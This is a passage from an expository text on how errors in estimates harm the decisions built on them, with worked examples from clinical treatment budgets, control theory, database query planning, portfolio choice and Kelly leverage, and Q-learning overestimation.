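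Kim and Jang's most detailed tests use a simulator of patients with sepsis and 21 treatment strategies, with a limit on the average number of treatments given. Because the patients are simulated, they could calculate each strategy's true survival rate and number of treatments almost exactly. They then added errors of known size and counted a violation whenever a rule led to a plan whose true average number of treatments exceeded the limit.

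The chance constraint produced no violations when the estimates understated costs by 10%. Violations occurred in 0.7% of cases when the understatement was 30%, in 9.2% at 40%, and in 33.1% at 50%. With the same understatements, the plug-in rule produced violations in 28.9% to 88.7% of cases, and 87 times as many as the chance constraint at 30%.

The chance constraint can tolerate so much error because it leaves a margin. Suppose the budget is 12 treatments, and a plan truly needs 12.5 on average, with a one in five chance of needing more than 17. The plan passes the plug-in rule if the estimates are 4% too low. It passes the chance constraint only if they are about 30% too low, which reduces the 17 to 12.

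In the simulation, the margin lowers survival relative to Kim and Jang's benchmark, the best plan whose true average cost is within the budget. Even with no added error, survival was 14.3 percentage points below the benchmark under the chance constraint and 0.5 points below it under the plug-in rule. But the benchmark permits plans that go over budget for many individual patients. At a budget of 12, the plan chosen by the plug-in rule went over 42.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the chance constraint. Whether the extra survival is worth the overruns depends on what happens when the treatments run out.

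Kim and Jang also separated errors in estimated outcomes from errors in estimated costs. Under the plug-in rule, outcome errors raised regret from 0.5 to 3.9 points but lowered violations from 12.8% to 6.3%. Cost errors left regret at 0.5 points and raised violations to 14.0%. The effects differ because the rule uses estimated outcomes to rank plans and estimated costs to check them against the budget. Outcome errors reduced violations because the highest-ranked plans tended to lie close to the budget, and the errors moved the choice away from them. A hospital that keeps going over budget will therefore not solve the problem by predicting survival more accurately.

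Errors that varied from plan to plan led to more violations than a larger understatement applied equally to every plan. In another test, on records of real intensive-care patients with simulated outcomes, Kim and Jang trained a simple statistical model to predict costs. It understated them by only 5.3% on average, but its errors for individual plans ranged from 28% too low to 79% too high. With these predictions, the chance constraint led to violations in 11.7% to 15.0% of cases, compared with 6.6% when every plan's cost was understated by 30% on the same records. Anyone who checked only the average error would have missed this problem.

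These percentages depend on the simulations. The safe range ended between 30% and 40% in the sepsis simulator, but it ended earlier in the intensive-care test. Kim and Jang also ran one test on real outcomes, from an app that sends notifications to people trying to drink less, but the true best plan there is unknown. They have not tested the rule in a hospital.

### Deciding how much to commit

Small errors usually don't change the plan when a planner is ranking options or testing them against a limit. If she is choosing an amount, every error changes the plan at least slightly, but small errors make the outcome only very slightly worse.

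Let V(x) be the value of committing an amount x, and x\* the best amount. If V is a smooth curve, it is flat at the top, so moving a small distance away from x\* hardly changes the value. More precisely,

V(x\*) − V(x) ≈ ½ k (x − x\*)²

where k measures how sharply the curve bends. If an error of e in the estimate shifts the commitment by m × e, regret is about ½ k m² e². An error twice as large costs four times as much. If a flood wall half a metre too high wastes £1 million, a wall one metre too high wastes about £4 million.

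Averaging over repeated estimates gives

expected regret ≈ ½ k m² × (bias² + variance)

The term in brackets is the average squared error, the usual statistical measure of accuracy. This is the only use of an estimate in which that error also directly measures the harm to the decision. Bias does as much harm here as noise of the same size.

The approximation holds only near the top of the curve. Further away, an error in one direction often does more harm than an equal error in the other. For example, a flood wall that is far too low can let a city flood, while one that is far too high only wastes money. Errors in an investor's choice of financial leverage are similarly lopsided.

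### Controlling a system with an estimated model

In engineering, one can calculate exactly how the squared-error rule works and where it stops working. Consider an autopilot that keeps a ship on course. At each moment the ship's deviation x gets multiplied by some number a, which depends on the ship, and a random push w from wind and waves comes on top. The autopilot can apply a correction u:

next x = a·x + u + w

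Suppose corrections are free and the goal is to keep the average squared deviation small. The best correction is u = −a·x, which cancels everything except the latest random push. An engineer who has only an estimate â sets u = −â·x. A fraction e = a − â of each deviation then carries over to the next moment, and the average squared deviation is larger than the best achievable by a factor of 1/(1 − e²). The excess, as a share of the minimum, is

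e² / (1 − e²)

The excess is 1% when e is 0.1 and 4.2% when e is 0.2, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the excess. At 0.5 the excess is 33%, and at 0.9 it is 426%. Once e reaches 1, each correction leaves the ship at least as far off course as before, and the deviations grow without limit.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the squared-error rule holds for a large class of such problems. "Certainty equivalence" is the control engineers' name for plug-in planning. In linear quadratic control, many quantities can affect each other in proportion to their size, and the engineer minimises the squared deviations plus the squared corrections. If the errors in the estimated model are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the excess cost of plug-in planning is at most a constant times ε². Errors in a fitted model typically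 shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so this bound on the excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

This was surprising because the field had mostly tried to protect controllers against errors in the model. Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a cautious controller and proved that its excess cost is at most proportional to ε. For small errors, the guarantee for plug-in planning is stronger. But Mania and colleagues point out that plug-in planning needs a much smaller ε to guarantee that the system is stable at all. They conclude that caution is important when uncertainty is moderate, and note that the experiments of Dean and colleagues are consistent with this.

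*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) has a version of the squared-error result that requires the model error to be below 1/(256‖P‖⁵), where ‖P‖ is a number that is larger for systems that are harder to control. If ‖P‖ is 2, the error has to be below 1/8,192. The requirement is there to make the proof work, and a real controller can tolerate much larger errors, as the autopilot does. But an engineer with a rough model can't use the proof to show that the plug-in controller is safe.

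### Estimates and plans in databases

Databases are a good place to check how well accuracy predicts regret, because researchers can run the same query under different plans and measure how long each takes. A query that involves several tables, such as customers, orders and complaints, requires the database to combine them in some order. If few customers have ever complained, combining customers with complaints first is much faster. The database therefore estimates how many rows each intermediate step will produce and picks the plan with the shortest estimated running time.

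The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is its q-error, the factor by which it is too high or too low. If the true number of rows is 100, estimates of 50 and 200 both have a q-error of 2. Suppose a planner chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total number of rows across its steps, and no estimate is off by more than a factor of q. The chosen plan's total can be underestimated by at most a factor of q, and the best plan's total overestimated by at most a factor of q, so the chosen plan's true total is at most q² times that of the best plan. Moerkotte, Neumann and Steidl proved a guarantee of this kind in 2009, which gave database researchers a good reason to reduce q-error.

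But the guarantee is weak when the errors are large. With q = 2, the plan costs at most 4 times as much as the best plan, but with q = 1,000 the limit is a million times as much. In 2020 Haritsa called such bounds impractically large for the errors that often occur. Han and colleagues in 2022 and Lee and colleagues in 2023 found that much lower q-errors do not always lead to better plans.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?*, looked for what does predict bad plans. They tested four published estimators on 123 queries from a standard benchmark. The estimators were often badly wrong, with median q-errors between 2 and about 100,000. For each query they calculated regret, the true cost of the chosen plan divided by that of the best plan. They checked whether the queries with the largest q-errors also had the most regret, using a rank correlation, which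 is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

The rank correlation between q-error and regret was 0.05. A different measure, which doesn't use the estimates at all, had a rank correlation of 0.54 with regret. It is the average cost ratio that would result if the estimates were so noisy that they contained no information. Suppose a query has three plans, and that with useless estimates each is equally likely to be chosen. If their costs are 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the measure is 1.1, and even a random choice does little harm. If their costs are 1, 10 and 1,000, the measure is 337. (In real queries the plans aren't equally likely, because some of them share steps.)

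The result was different when Mandarapu and Kunkunuru replaced the estimators' errors with small random ones. The best predictor of regret was then how close the query was to a point where the best plan changes. If the nearest alternative costs twice as much as the best plan in the steps they don't share, every estimate can be off by a factor of up to √2 (about 1.41) before the choice changes. Closeness to such a point had a rank correlation with regret of 0.70 on the same benchmark and 0.79 on a second one about films, higher than q-error's. As the errors grew, the correlation fell to about zero.

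The formula for two options explains both findings. When errors are small compared with most gaps, they lead to the wrong choice only where the options are nearly tied, so regret occurs there. When errors are very large, the choice is almost random and expected regret approaches D/2, so regret is greatest where the options are far apart. Making a bad estimate even worse then hardly matters, which is probably why q-error predicted so little.

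Row counts are only a rough measure of the work a plan takes, so the researchers repeated the test with running times in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They ran the plans it chose using each estimator's numbers and compared their times with those of the plans it chose using the true numbers. One query took 32.6 seconds with the estimated numbers and 1.3 seconds with the true ones. Across 110 queries, regret had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the measure based on differences between plans and −0.16 with q-error.

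This is a preprint from one company, but its authors published their hypotheses and decision rules before running the tests, and they reported a hypothesis that failed. They left out 23 of the benchmark's 146 queries because counting the true number of rows took too long, and these may well be the queries where a bad plan does the most harm. On the film benchmark, where the estimators were more accurate, the measure that did so well on the first benchmark was not the best predictor.

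Accuracy still matters despite the low correlation for q-error. That correlation compares different queries, and an estimator with no errors would have no regret on any of them. The alternative measure can show which queries are at risk but not which estimator to use. A database also can't calculate it in advance, because it depends on the true costs of the plans, and a database that knew those wouldn't need estimates. One response is decision-focused learning, which trains an estimator according to the quality of the resulting plans.

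## Estimated risk and financial leverage in investment

Investors use estimates to decide which assets to hold and how much money to commit to them. Errors in these estimates can do more harm than errors in a choice from a short list. A portfolio can combine assets in any proportions, so an optimiser can search endless combinations and may pick one that looks good only because the estimates are wrong. An investor who borrows can also lose everything she owns because of a modest error about risk.

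### Minimising an estimated variance

In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing portfolios by the mean and variance of their returns, with variance as the measure of risk. In the simplest version of his method, the investor ignores the means and chooses the mix of assets with the lowest variance.

Suppose two assets move independently and each has a true variance of 1. The best portfolio holds half of each and has a variance of 0.5. Now suppose the estimated variances are 0.8 and 1.2, which are right on average. For independent assets, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so the plug-in portfolio puts 60% in the first asset and 40% in the second. Its estimated variance is 0.48 and its true variance is 0.52. The investor thinks her portfolio is safer than any mix of these assets can be, but it is slightly riskier than an equal split.

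A portfolio optimiser puts too much into assets whose risk the data understate, or whose ups and downs happened to cancel each other out in the past. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) called this "error maximization" and considered it the major problem with the method. *Efficient Asset Management* (1998) describes it as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out". The 1989 paper also notes that simple equal weights can give better results.

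With two assets the damage is small, but it grows with the number of assets relative to the number of observations. We can see why by treating the problem as a regression, the standard way of explaining one quantity by others. Start with all the money in asset 1, then move a share w₂ into asset 2, a share w₃ into asset 3, and so on. The portfolio's return is

r₁ − w₂(r₁ − r₂) − w₃(r₁ − r₃) − …

Minimising the variance of this return means choosing the shares so that the differences in brackets explain as much of r₁ as possible. With p assets, the investor fits p numbers to her n observations: p − 1 shares and one average. Each fitted number lets the regression follow some of the noise, which removes about 1/n of the variance that is truly left over. On new data the noise is different, so the fitted shares add variance instead. For independent, normally distributed returns, the results are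 approximately

perceived variance = (1 − p/n) × true minimum

realised variance = true minimum / (1 − p/n)

The perceived variance is the estimated variance of the chosen portfolio, and the realised variance is that portfolio's variance on new data. The table shows both for 200 observations, as multiples of the lowest achievable variance.

| Number of assets | Perceived variance | Realised variance |
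|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

With 100 assets, the investor's estimated variance is half the true minimum, and the actual variance of her portfolio is double that minimum. Her disappointment is 1.5 times the true minimum variance, and her regret is equal to it. Selection caused only disappointment for Smith and Winkler's executive, whose options were equally good, but it also causes the investor regret because following the noise leads her away from the best portfolio. With 200 assets, she could find a portfolio whose return never varied in her data, and she would think it riskless.

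This can happen even when the estimate of how the assets vary together is unbiased. *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (Bouchaud and Potters, 2009) points out that if the investor fixes her weights without looking at past returns, the usual estimate of her portfolio's risk is unbiased and quite accurate. The estimate becomes biased when she uses the same returns to choose the weights.

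El Karoui (2010), in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, illustrates the cause with independent assets that all have a variance of 1. Every combination whose squared weights add up to 1 then also has a true variance of 1, so none is less risky than another. But with 100 assets and a year of daily data (about 250 observations), the lowest estimated variance among these combinations is only about 0.14, and an optimiser would put a lot of money into that combination.

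Longer histories reduce these errors, but slowly. Bouchaud and Potters give 500 stocks and 2,500 trading days, about ten years, as typical numbers. By the formulas, an investor with that much data would still estimate a variance 20% below the optimal portfolio's true variance and end up with one 25% above it. Ten years is also long enough for companies and markets to change. Real returns have fat tails, with extreme moves more common than in a normal distribution. El Karoui shows that fat tails make the understatement of risk larger, and that the bootstrap, a common resampling technique, generally doesn't measure it correctly.

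### Measures based on large losses

Variance counts pleasant surprises as risk, so banks and insurers often prefer measures that look only at losses. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If VaR is the loss that marks the start of that worst 5%, then for smoothly distributed losses

CVaR = E[loss | loss ≥ VaR]

An investor with 1,000 days of data estimates CVaR at the 95% level by averaging the 50 worst days, so the other 950 barely affect the estimate. If returns are normally distributed, she needs nearly three times as many observations to estimate this CVaR as to estimate the standard deviation with the same percentage precision. At the 99% level, she needs about six times as many.

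Mausser and Romanko studied what happens when an investor chooses the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk of this kind. They call the gap between its actual and its perceived risk "optimism", which is disappointment applied to risk, and attribute it to two causes. Both appear if we imagine estimating the chosen portfolio's risk again on fresh data:

optimism = (actual risk − average estimate on fresh data) + (average estimate on fresh data − estimate on the original data)

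The first bracket is the bias of the risk estimator, which would exist even if the investor had chosen her portfolio without using the data. For example, with 20 months of data, the worst 5% is a single month. If returns are normal with a mean of zero, the worst of 20 months is on average 1.87 standard deviations below zero, but the true CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations. The estimate is therefore on average about 9% too low for any fixed portfolio. The second bracket measures *exploitation*, the optimiser's use of chance patterns in the data. Because estimated CVaR depends on so few days, the optimiser can lower it a lot by avoiding assets that fell on those days. Optimism grows with the sampling error in the data and with the optimiser's freedom to adjust the portfolio.

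Mausser and Romanko found that an investor who wants low CVaR can sometimes get it by minimising something else, such as variance. If returns are normal and the average return is fixed, the portfolio with the lowest true variance also has the lowest true CVaR. The investor can then look for that portfolio using all 1,000 days of data, instead of only the worst 50. If returns are lopsided, the two portfolios differ slightly, and minimising variance helps only if that difference raises CVaR by less than the extra noise from using only 50 days would. Advertisers make a similar trade-off when they rank customers by their chance of buying instead of by the advert's effect, accepting a less accurate target for a less noisy estimate.

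The *entropic risk measure* gives even more weight to rare, very large losses. Its definition is

entropic risk = (1/α) × log E[exp(α × loss)]

where α measures how strongly the decision maker dislikes large losses. When α is close to zero, entropic risk is close to the average loss. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, explain that it equals the lowest premium at which an insurer with this attitude would cover the loss.

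An insurer usually estimates entropic risk by replacing the expectation E with the average over past losses. That average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average, so the risk estimate is biased even before anyone uses it to compare or choose options. This is because the logarithm flattens out, so an average that is too high raises it by less than an average that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

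An insurer covers a policy with a 1% chance of a £5 million loss. Her α is 1 when losses are measured in millions, so the policy's entropic risk is £0.91 million. If she has records of 50 similar policies, there is a 61% chance that none of them had a loss, in which case she estimates the risk as zero. If exactly one had a loss, she estimates it as £1.37 million. Averaged over all possible sets of 50 records, her estimate is £0.60 million, which is a third too low, even though her estimate of the average loss is unbiased.

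Sadana and colleagues found in simulations that strongly risk-averse insurers significantly underestimate risk even with 500 observations. Optimising adds a second bias, the optimizer's curse. In their case study, an insurer sets the terms of cover for households whose losses may be correlated, as in a flood. If the insurer tuned its model on held-out data without correcting the bias in the risk estimate, it could end up with significantly higher risk. Correcting this bias led it to charge higher and more accurate premiums.

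### How much to invest

Underestimating risk is most dangerous when the investor also uses the estimate to decide how much to borrow. Suppose her portfolio's yearly return averages m above the interest rate on cash, with variance v. Let f be her financial leverage, which is below 1 if she keeps some money in cash. If the portfolio returns r above cash in some period, her capital is multiplied by about 1 + fr, relative to leaving it all in cash.

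Because these multiples compound, her long-run growth depends on the average of log(1 + fr). For small returns, log(1 + fr) is close to fr − f²r²/2, and the average of r² is close to v. Therefore

growth = fm − f²v/2

The first term is the extra return from a larger position. The second is the cost of fluctuation: someone who loses 50% and then gains 50% is down 25%. Growth is highest where its slope, m − fv, is zero:

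best f = m/v

The *Kelly rule* is named after John Kelly, who proposed maximising long-run growth in 1956. It sets financial leverage at f = m/v, where m is the mean yearly return above cash and v is the variance of yearly returns. Growth above cash is then m²/(2v). If the mean return is 5% above cash and the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) is 20%, then v is 0.04. The best financial leverage is 1.25, which gives growth of 3.1 percentage points a year above cash.

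If the investor takes c times the best position, she gets c(2 − c) times the best growth:

| Position, as a multiple of the best | Growth, as a share of the best |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | −300% |

Growth falls by the same amount whether a position is too large or too small by a given amount, but underestimating the variance by a given factor reduces growth more than overestimating it, because the rule divides by the variance, v. An investor who estimates the variance at half its true value takes twice the best position and loses all her growth. If she estimates it at double, she takes half the best position and keeps 75% of the maximum growth. Volatility is the square root of variance, so estimating it at 14% when it is really 20% is enough to remove all growth.

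Errors can be much larger with a minimum-variance portfolio. With 100 assets and 200 observations, the realised variance is four times the perceived variance. If the portfolio's true volatility is 20%, the investor thinks it is 10%. With a mean return of 5%, she would choose a leverage of 5 instead of 1.25, and her growth rate would be 25 percentage points a year below that of cash.

Too large a position does harm even without borrowing. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) gives the example of a stock that is equally likely to rise by half or fall by a third in each period, while a bond pays 5%. The best strategy keeps 20% in the stock and restores that share after every move. An investor who keeps 46% in the stock grows slightly more slowly than one who holds only bonds. With everything in the stock, long-run growth is zero, because a rise of a half and a fall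 of a third cancel. Yet the stock's average return is above 8%, so an investor who looked only at averages would prefer it to the bond.

The growth formula also leaves out ruin, because it assumes small returns. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) shows that expected log growth is minus infinity if there is any chance of a loss larger than 1/f in a single period. At a financial leverage of 5, that means a fall of more than 20%, and the American stock market fell by slightly more than that on 19 October 1987. An investor who estimates variance from a calm period may calculate a comfortable growth rate for a position that would eventually ruin her. *Leverage and Uncertainty* (2016) finds that fat tails on the downside make the best position smaller, but that investors have to judge the size of those tails themselves, so their answers can differ widely.

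### The average return is harder to estimate

Errors in the estimated mean return are usually larger than errors in the estimated variance. The average return over 20 years depends only on the starting and ending prices, so daily data are no better than yearly data for estimating it. If the true mean is 5% and volatility is 20%, the standard error of the estimated mean is 20%/√20, or about 4.5 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the mean itself. Daily data do help in estimating the variance, because 20 years of them contain about 5,000 observations of how much the price moves. If volatility is constant and returns are normal, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 2%, which does almost no harm.

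Let m̂ be an unbiased estimate of the mean with standard error s, and suppose that the investor knows the variance. She takes the position m̂/v, so her growth is m̂m/v − m̂²/(2v). On average m̂ equals m, but m̂² averages m² + s², which gives

expected growth = (m² − s²)/(2v)

By the same squared-error rule that applies to commitments, the noise lowers growth by an average of s²/(2v), or 2.5 of the 3.1 percentage points. The loss varies widely around this average. There is a 13% chance that the estimate is below zero, in which case the investor bets against an asset that beats cash on average, and another 13% chance that it is more than twice the true mean. In both cases her wealth grows more slowly than cash. She would need 160 years of data from an unchanging market to reduce the average loss to a tenth of the best growth.

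She can do better by taking a fixed fraction k of the position that her estimate recommends. The fraction with the highest expected growth is

best k = m² / (m² + s²)

With these numbers k is 0.56, and expected growth rises from 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. She can't calculate k exactly, because it depends on the true mean. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a paper on the design of quantitative investment systems, gives a formula of the same form, with the typical strength of an investor's true opportunities in place of m². If the noise in her estimates is as large as that typical strength, the best fraction is a half, and taking the full position gives no expected growth.

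### Fractional Kelly

Taking a fixed fraction of the Kelly position is called *fractional Kelly*, and many professional investors use half. They often justify this by their tolerance for losses, since half the position has half the volatility and keeps 75% of the growth if the estimates are right. Estimation error is a separate reason to take less than the full position, and it applies even to an investor who cares only about growth.

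*Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) describes work by Rising and Wyner that connects fractional Kelly to shrinkage. Rising and Wyner pulled the estimated mean return towards the interest rate on cash, then applied the full Kelly rule. This is equivalent to taking a fraction of the original position, so an investor who multiplies her estimate of the mean by 0.56 takes 0.56 times the position. *The Axiomatic Trader* warns against both shrinking the estimates and taking a fraction of the resulting position, because an investor who shrinks her estimates correctly and then halves her position corrects the same error twice. This is safer than not correcting the error at all, but it gives up growth.

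Taking only a fraction of the Kelly position limits the harm from a bad estimate but does not correct the estimate. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) calculates the half-Kelly position for the American stock market from a return of 8%, a volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 2%. The result is a financial leverage of 1.33, so even a half-Kelly investor would have to borrow. If the true return were 5%, the full Kelly position would be 1.33, and the investor would have no margin for error.

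The same paper also shows that when the mean is uncertain, an investor who dislikes uncertainty about her final wealth should borrow less the longer she plans to invest. Good and bad years partly cancel out over time, but a mistake about the mean has the same effect every year, so its contribution to the variance of the logarithm of her final wealth grows with the square of the horizon.

### Equal weights

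Markowitz's full method also uses estimated means, so it has the same problem for every asset at once. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested whether an investor would do better without any estimates. They compared 14 optimising methods with the 1/N rule, which puts an equal share into each of N assets. Their seven datasets included American industries, national stock markets and groups of American companies. Each month, they chose the weights using only earlier data, typically from the previous 120 months, and then recorded the return in the following month.

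None of the 14 methods was consistently better than equal weights. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the volatility. For portfolios of American stock-market sectors, the draft of the study, *1/N* (2006), reports a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.19 for equal weights. The plain Markowitz portfolio had a ratio of 0.38 when DeMiguel and colleagues chose its weights in hindsight from the whole dataset, but only 0.08 when they chose the weights in advance.

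The hindsight figure of 0.38, which DeMiguel and colleagues treat as performance without estimation error, is probably higher than the best portfolio could achieve, because an optimiser that has already seen the returns also exploits their noise. Some of the fall to 0.08 is therefore disappointment and not regret. The comparison with equal weights avoids this problem because neither portfolio used later data, and the optimiser still did worse than equal weighting, which uses no estimates.

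A two-asset example in the draft shows how this happens. Both assets truly have a mean return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. If the investor estimates the first mean at 9%, the method puts 635% of her money in the first asset and −535% in the second. (A negative weight means short selling, or borrowing an asset to sell it.) She expects a return of 14.4% and gets 8%, while her volatility rises from 20% to 26%. In one of the real datasets, the weights ranged from about −3.8 million per cent to 970,000 per cent. That range is partly an artefact, because the study rescales the weights to add up to 100% or −100%, which inflates them enormously when they nearly cancel out.

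DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated, using figures typical of the American stock market, that the Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Errors in the estimated means added much more to this requirement than errors in the estimated covariances. Equal weights had less of an advantage when there were few assets, because there was less to estimate and because spreading money evenly over a few assets diversifies less effectively.

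### Replies to the equal-weights result

Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that "error maximization" was hype. He reasoned that when assets are close substitutes, small errors change the weights a lot but hardly change the portfolio's returns, and that when assets are very different, small errors hardly change the weights. Michaud answered that even in Kritzman's examples, optimised portfolios did worse on average than equally weighted ones on new data.

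Kritzman's reasoning is similar to the point that a wrong choice between nearly tied options does little harm. It holds if the investor can't sell short. In the two-asset example, she would then put everything into the first asset, and her volatility would be 20% instead of 19.95%. But if she can sell short, a one-point error can lead her to make a huge bet on the difference between two nearly identical assets. In the tests by DeMiguel and colleagues, the methods that worked best despite error combined a ban on short selling with some form of shrinkage. One of these minimised variance without using the estimated means.

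Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the poor results on the inputs. They argued that estimating expected returns from short, recent samples often produces figures too implausible for any sensible investor to use. With simple inputs based on longer histories, they found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with modest forecasting ability benefited substantially from Markowitz's approach, even after trading costs. Both results are consistent with the original finding, which concerned methods that depend mainly on past returns. But they show that the original finding doesn't give an investor with better information a reason to avoid optimising, although an investor can easily overestimate her own forecasting ability.

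The equal-weights rule also does well for reasons other than errors in competing rules. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that as the number of assets grows, equal weights become optimal if a single common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away. Industry portfolios roughly meet these conditions, since they mostly rise and fall with the market.

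Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. The table compares some of their monthly Sharpe ratios, calculated after trading costs, with those in the 2006 draft.

| Data | Study | Markowitz, in hindsight | Markowitz, on new data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
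| American sectors | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| National stock markets | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| National stock markets | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| American shares grouped by size and other traits | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| American shares grouped by size and other traits | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

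Again no method beat equal weights on every dataset and measure, but more methods beat them on some. On the last dataset, the plain Markowitz portfolio had more than twice the Sharpe ratio of equal weights, a statistically significant difference. Minimising variance with short selling allowed gave erratic results. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.30 on 21 portfolios of American shares but −0.33 with three more portfolios in the dataset. An investor would have had to know in advance which method suited which assets.

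### Adjusting financial leverage to volatility

Since variance is easier to estimate than the mean return, an investor might keep her estimate of the mean fixed and adjust only for changes in variance. Volatility tends to persist, so one volatile month usually follows another. Under the Kelly rule, she should halve her position when the variance doubles, provided the mean return stays the same.

Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, tested a rule of this kind, which sets each month's position in inverse proportion to the variance of the previous month's daily returns. They found that it improved the trade-off between return and risk for the American stock market and for several well-known strategies. The rule depends on the assumption about the mean, because if investors demanded returns that rose in proportion to variance, m/v would stay constant and the best financial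 leverage would never change. Moreira and Muir's results suggest that returns rise too little after turbulent months to make up for the added risk.

Cederburg, O'Doherty, Wang and Yan (2020), in *On the Performance of Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, repeated the test on 103 stock strategies. They found no systematic improvement when they compared each managed strategy directly with its original. The earlier gains came largely from combining the managed and original strategies in the best proportions, which an investor could only have known afterwards. When Cederburg and colleagues estimated the proportions from past data, the combinations usually did worse than the original strategies. The best proportions depend on average returns, so investors who combine the strategies still have to estimate those returns.

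## Planning with learned models, value estimates and reward scores

A robot's actions change the situation in which it has to act next, so its planner has to estimate the value of whole sequences of actions. Errors can build up along the sequence. An investor who adjusts her position every month also makes a series of decisions, but her trades barely affect the market she faces the next month.

### States, actions and value

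Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards, has a few terms for these problems. A *state* is the current situation, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. In each state, the agent (the program or machine that acts) takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward* and moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount* γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps from now counts for γᵏ of its size. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

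The *value* of a policy in some state is the expected sum of its discounted rewards from there. Actions have values too. Q(s, a) is the expected sum if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. If the action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, then

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)]

*Q-learning* estimates these values from experience. After every step, the program moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the right-hand side of this equation. The true values in the next state are unknown, so the program uses the highest of its current estimates for that state.

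### How overestimation passes backwards

Q-learning chooses the highest of several noisy estimates at every step, which leads to the optimizer's curse. Suppose a game never gives any reward, so every action is worth 0. Each state offers two actions that lead to the same next state, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so on average it is 0.5 too high.

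One step earlier, both actions inherit this overestimate, reduced by the discount to 0.45 if γ is 0.9. Their estimates also contain new errors, and taking the higher one adds another 0.5, which makes 0.95. In general,

overestimate = 0.5 + γ × (overestimate one step later)

| Decisions left in the game | Average overestimate, γ = 0.9 | Average overestimate, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
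| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 4.78 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 31.70 |
| No end | 5.00 | 50.00 |

Thrun and Schwartz described this overestimation in 1993. They considered m equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, and found that each update adds an average overestimate of γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where γ is the discount factor. With ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the average is about 0.74ε.

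The overestimate can change the agent's choice because it is larger where there are more actions or less data. Suppose the agent can stop for a guaranteed reward of 0.3, or continue to a state with two actions whose true value is zero but whose estimates are noisy. With a discount of 0.9, the agent estimates the value of continuing as 0.9 three times in four. In those cases it continues and forgoes the 0.3, so its expected regret is 0.225.

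DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen, reached human-level performance on many of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that DQN substantially overestimated values in some games, and showed that errors in value estimates can cause overestimation whatever their source.

Van Hasselt had proposed a remedy in 2010, called *Double Q-learning*. The program keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, based on different experience. It uses one to choose the next action and the other to value it:

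target = r + γ × Q_B(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

In the game that never pays, the action with the highest estimate in A usually has a positive error in A. Its error in B is independent and averages zero, so using B's estimate removes the overestimate at every step. Deng and colleagues split their data in two for the same reason. If the actions differ in true value, Double Q-learning tends to underestimate, because the highest estimate in A sometimes belongs to a worse action, and B's estimate of that action's value is unbiased.

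According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this separation removes the upward bias whether the errors come from chance or from the limits of the model. That is true only if the errors in A and B are independent. Double DQN, the neural network version, uses an older copy of the same network to value the action instead of training a second network. The two copies share most of their experience, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

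### How errors in a model affect estimated value

An agent can also learn a model that predicts the reward and the next state for each action, and then use it to plan. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the predicted rewards are off by at most ε, and the model puts at most a share p of the probability on the wrong next states. The estimated value of any fixed policy is then off by at most

value error ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γp/(1 − γ)²

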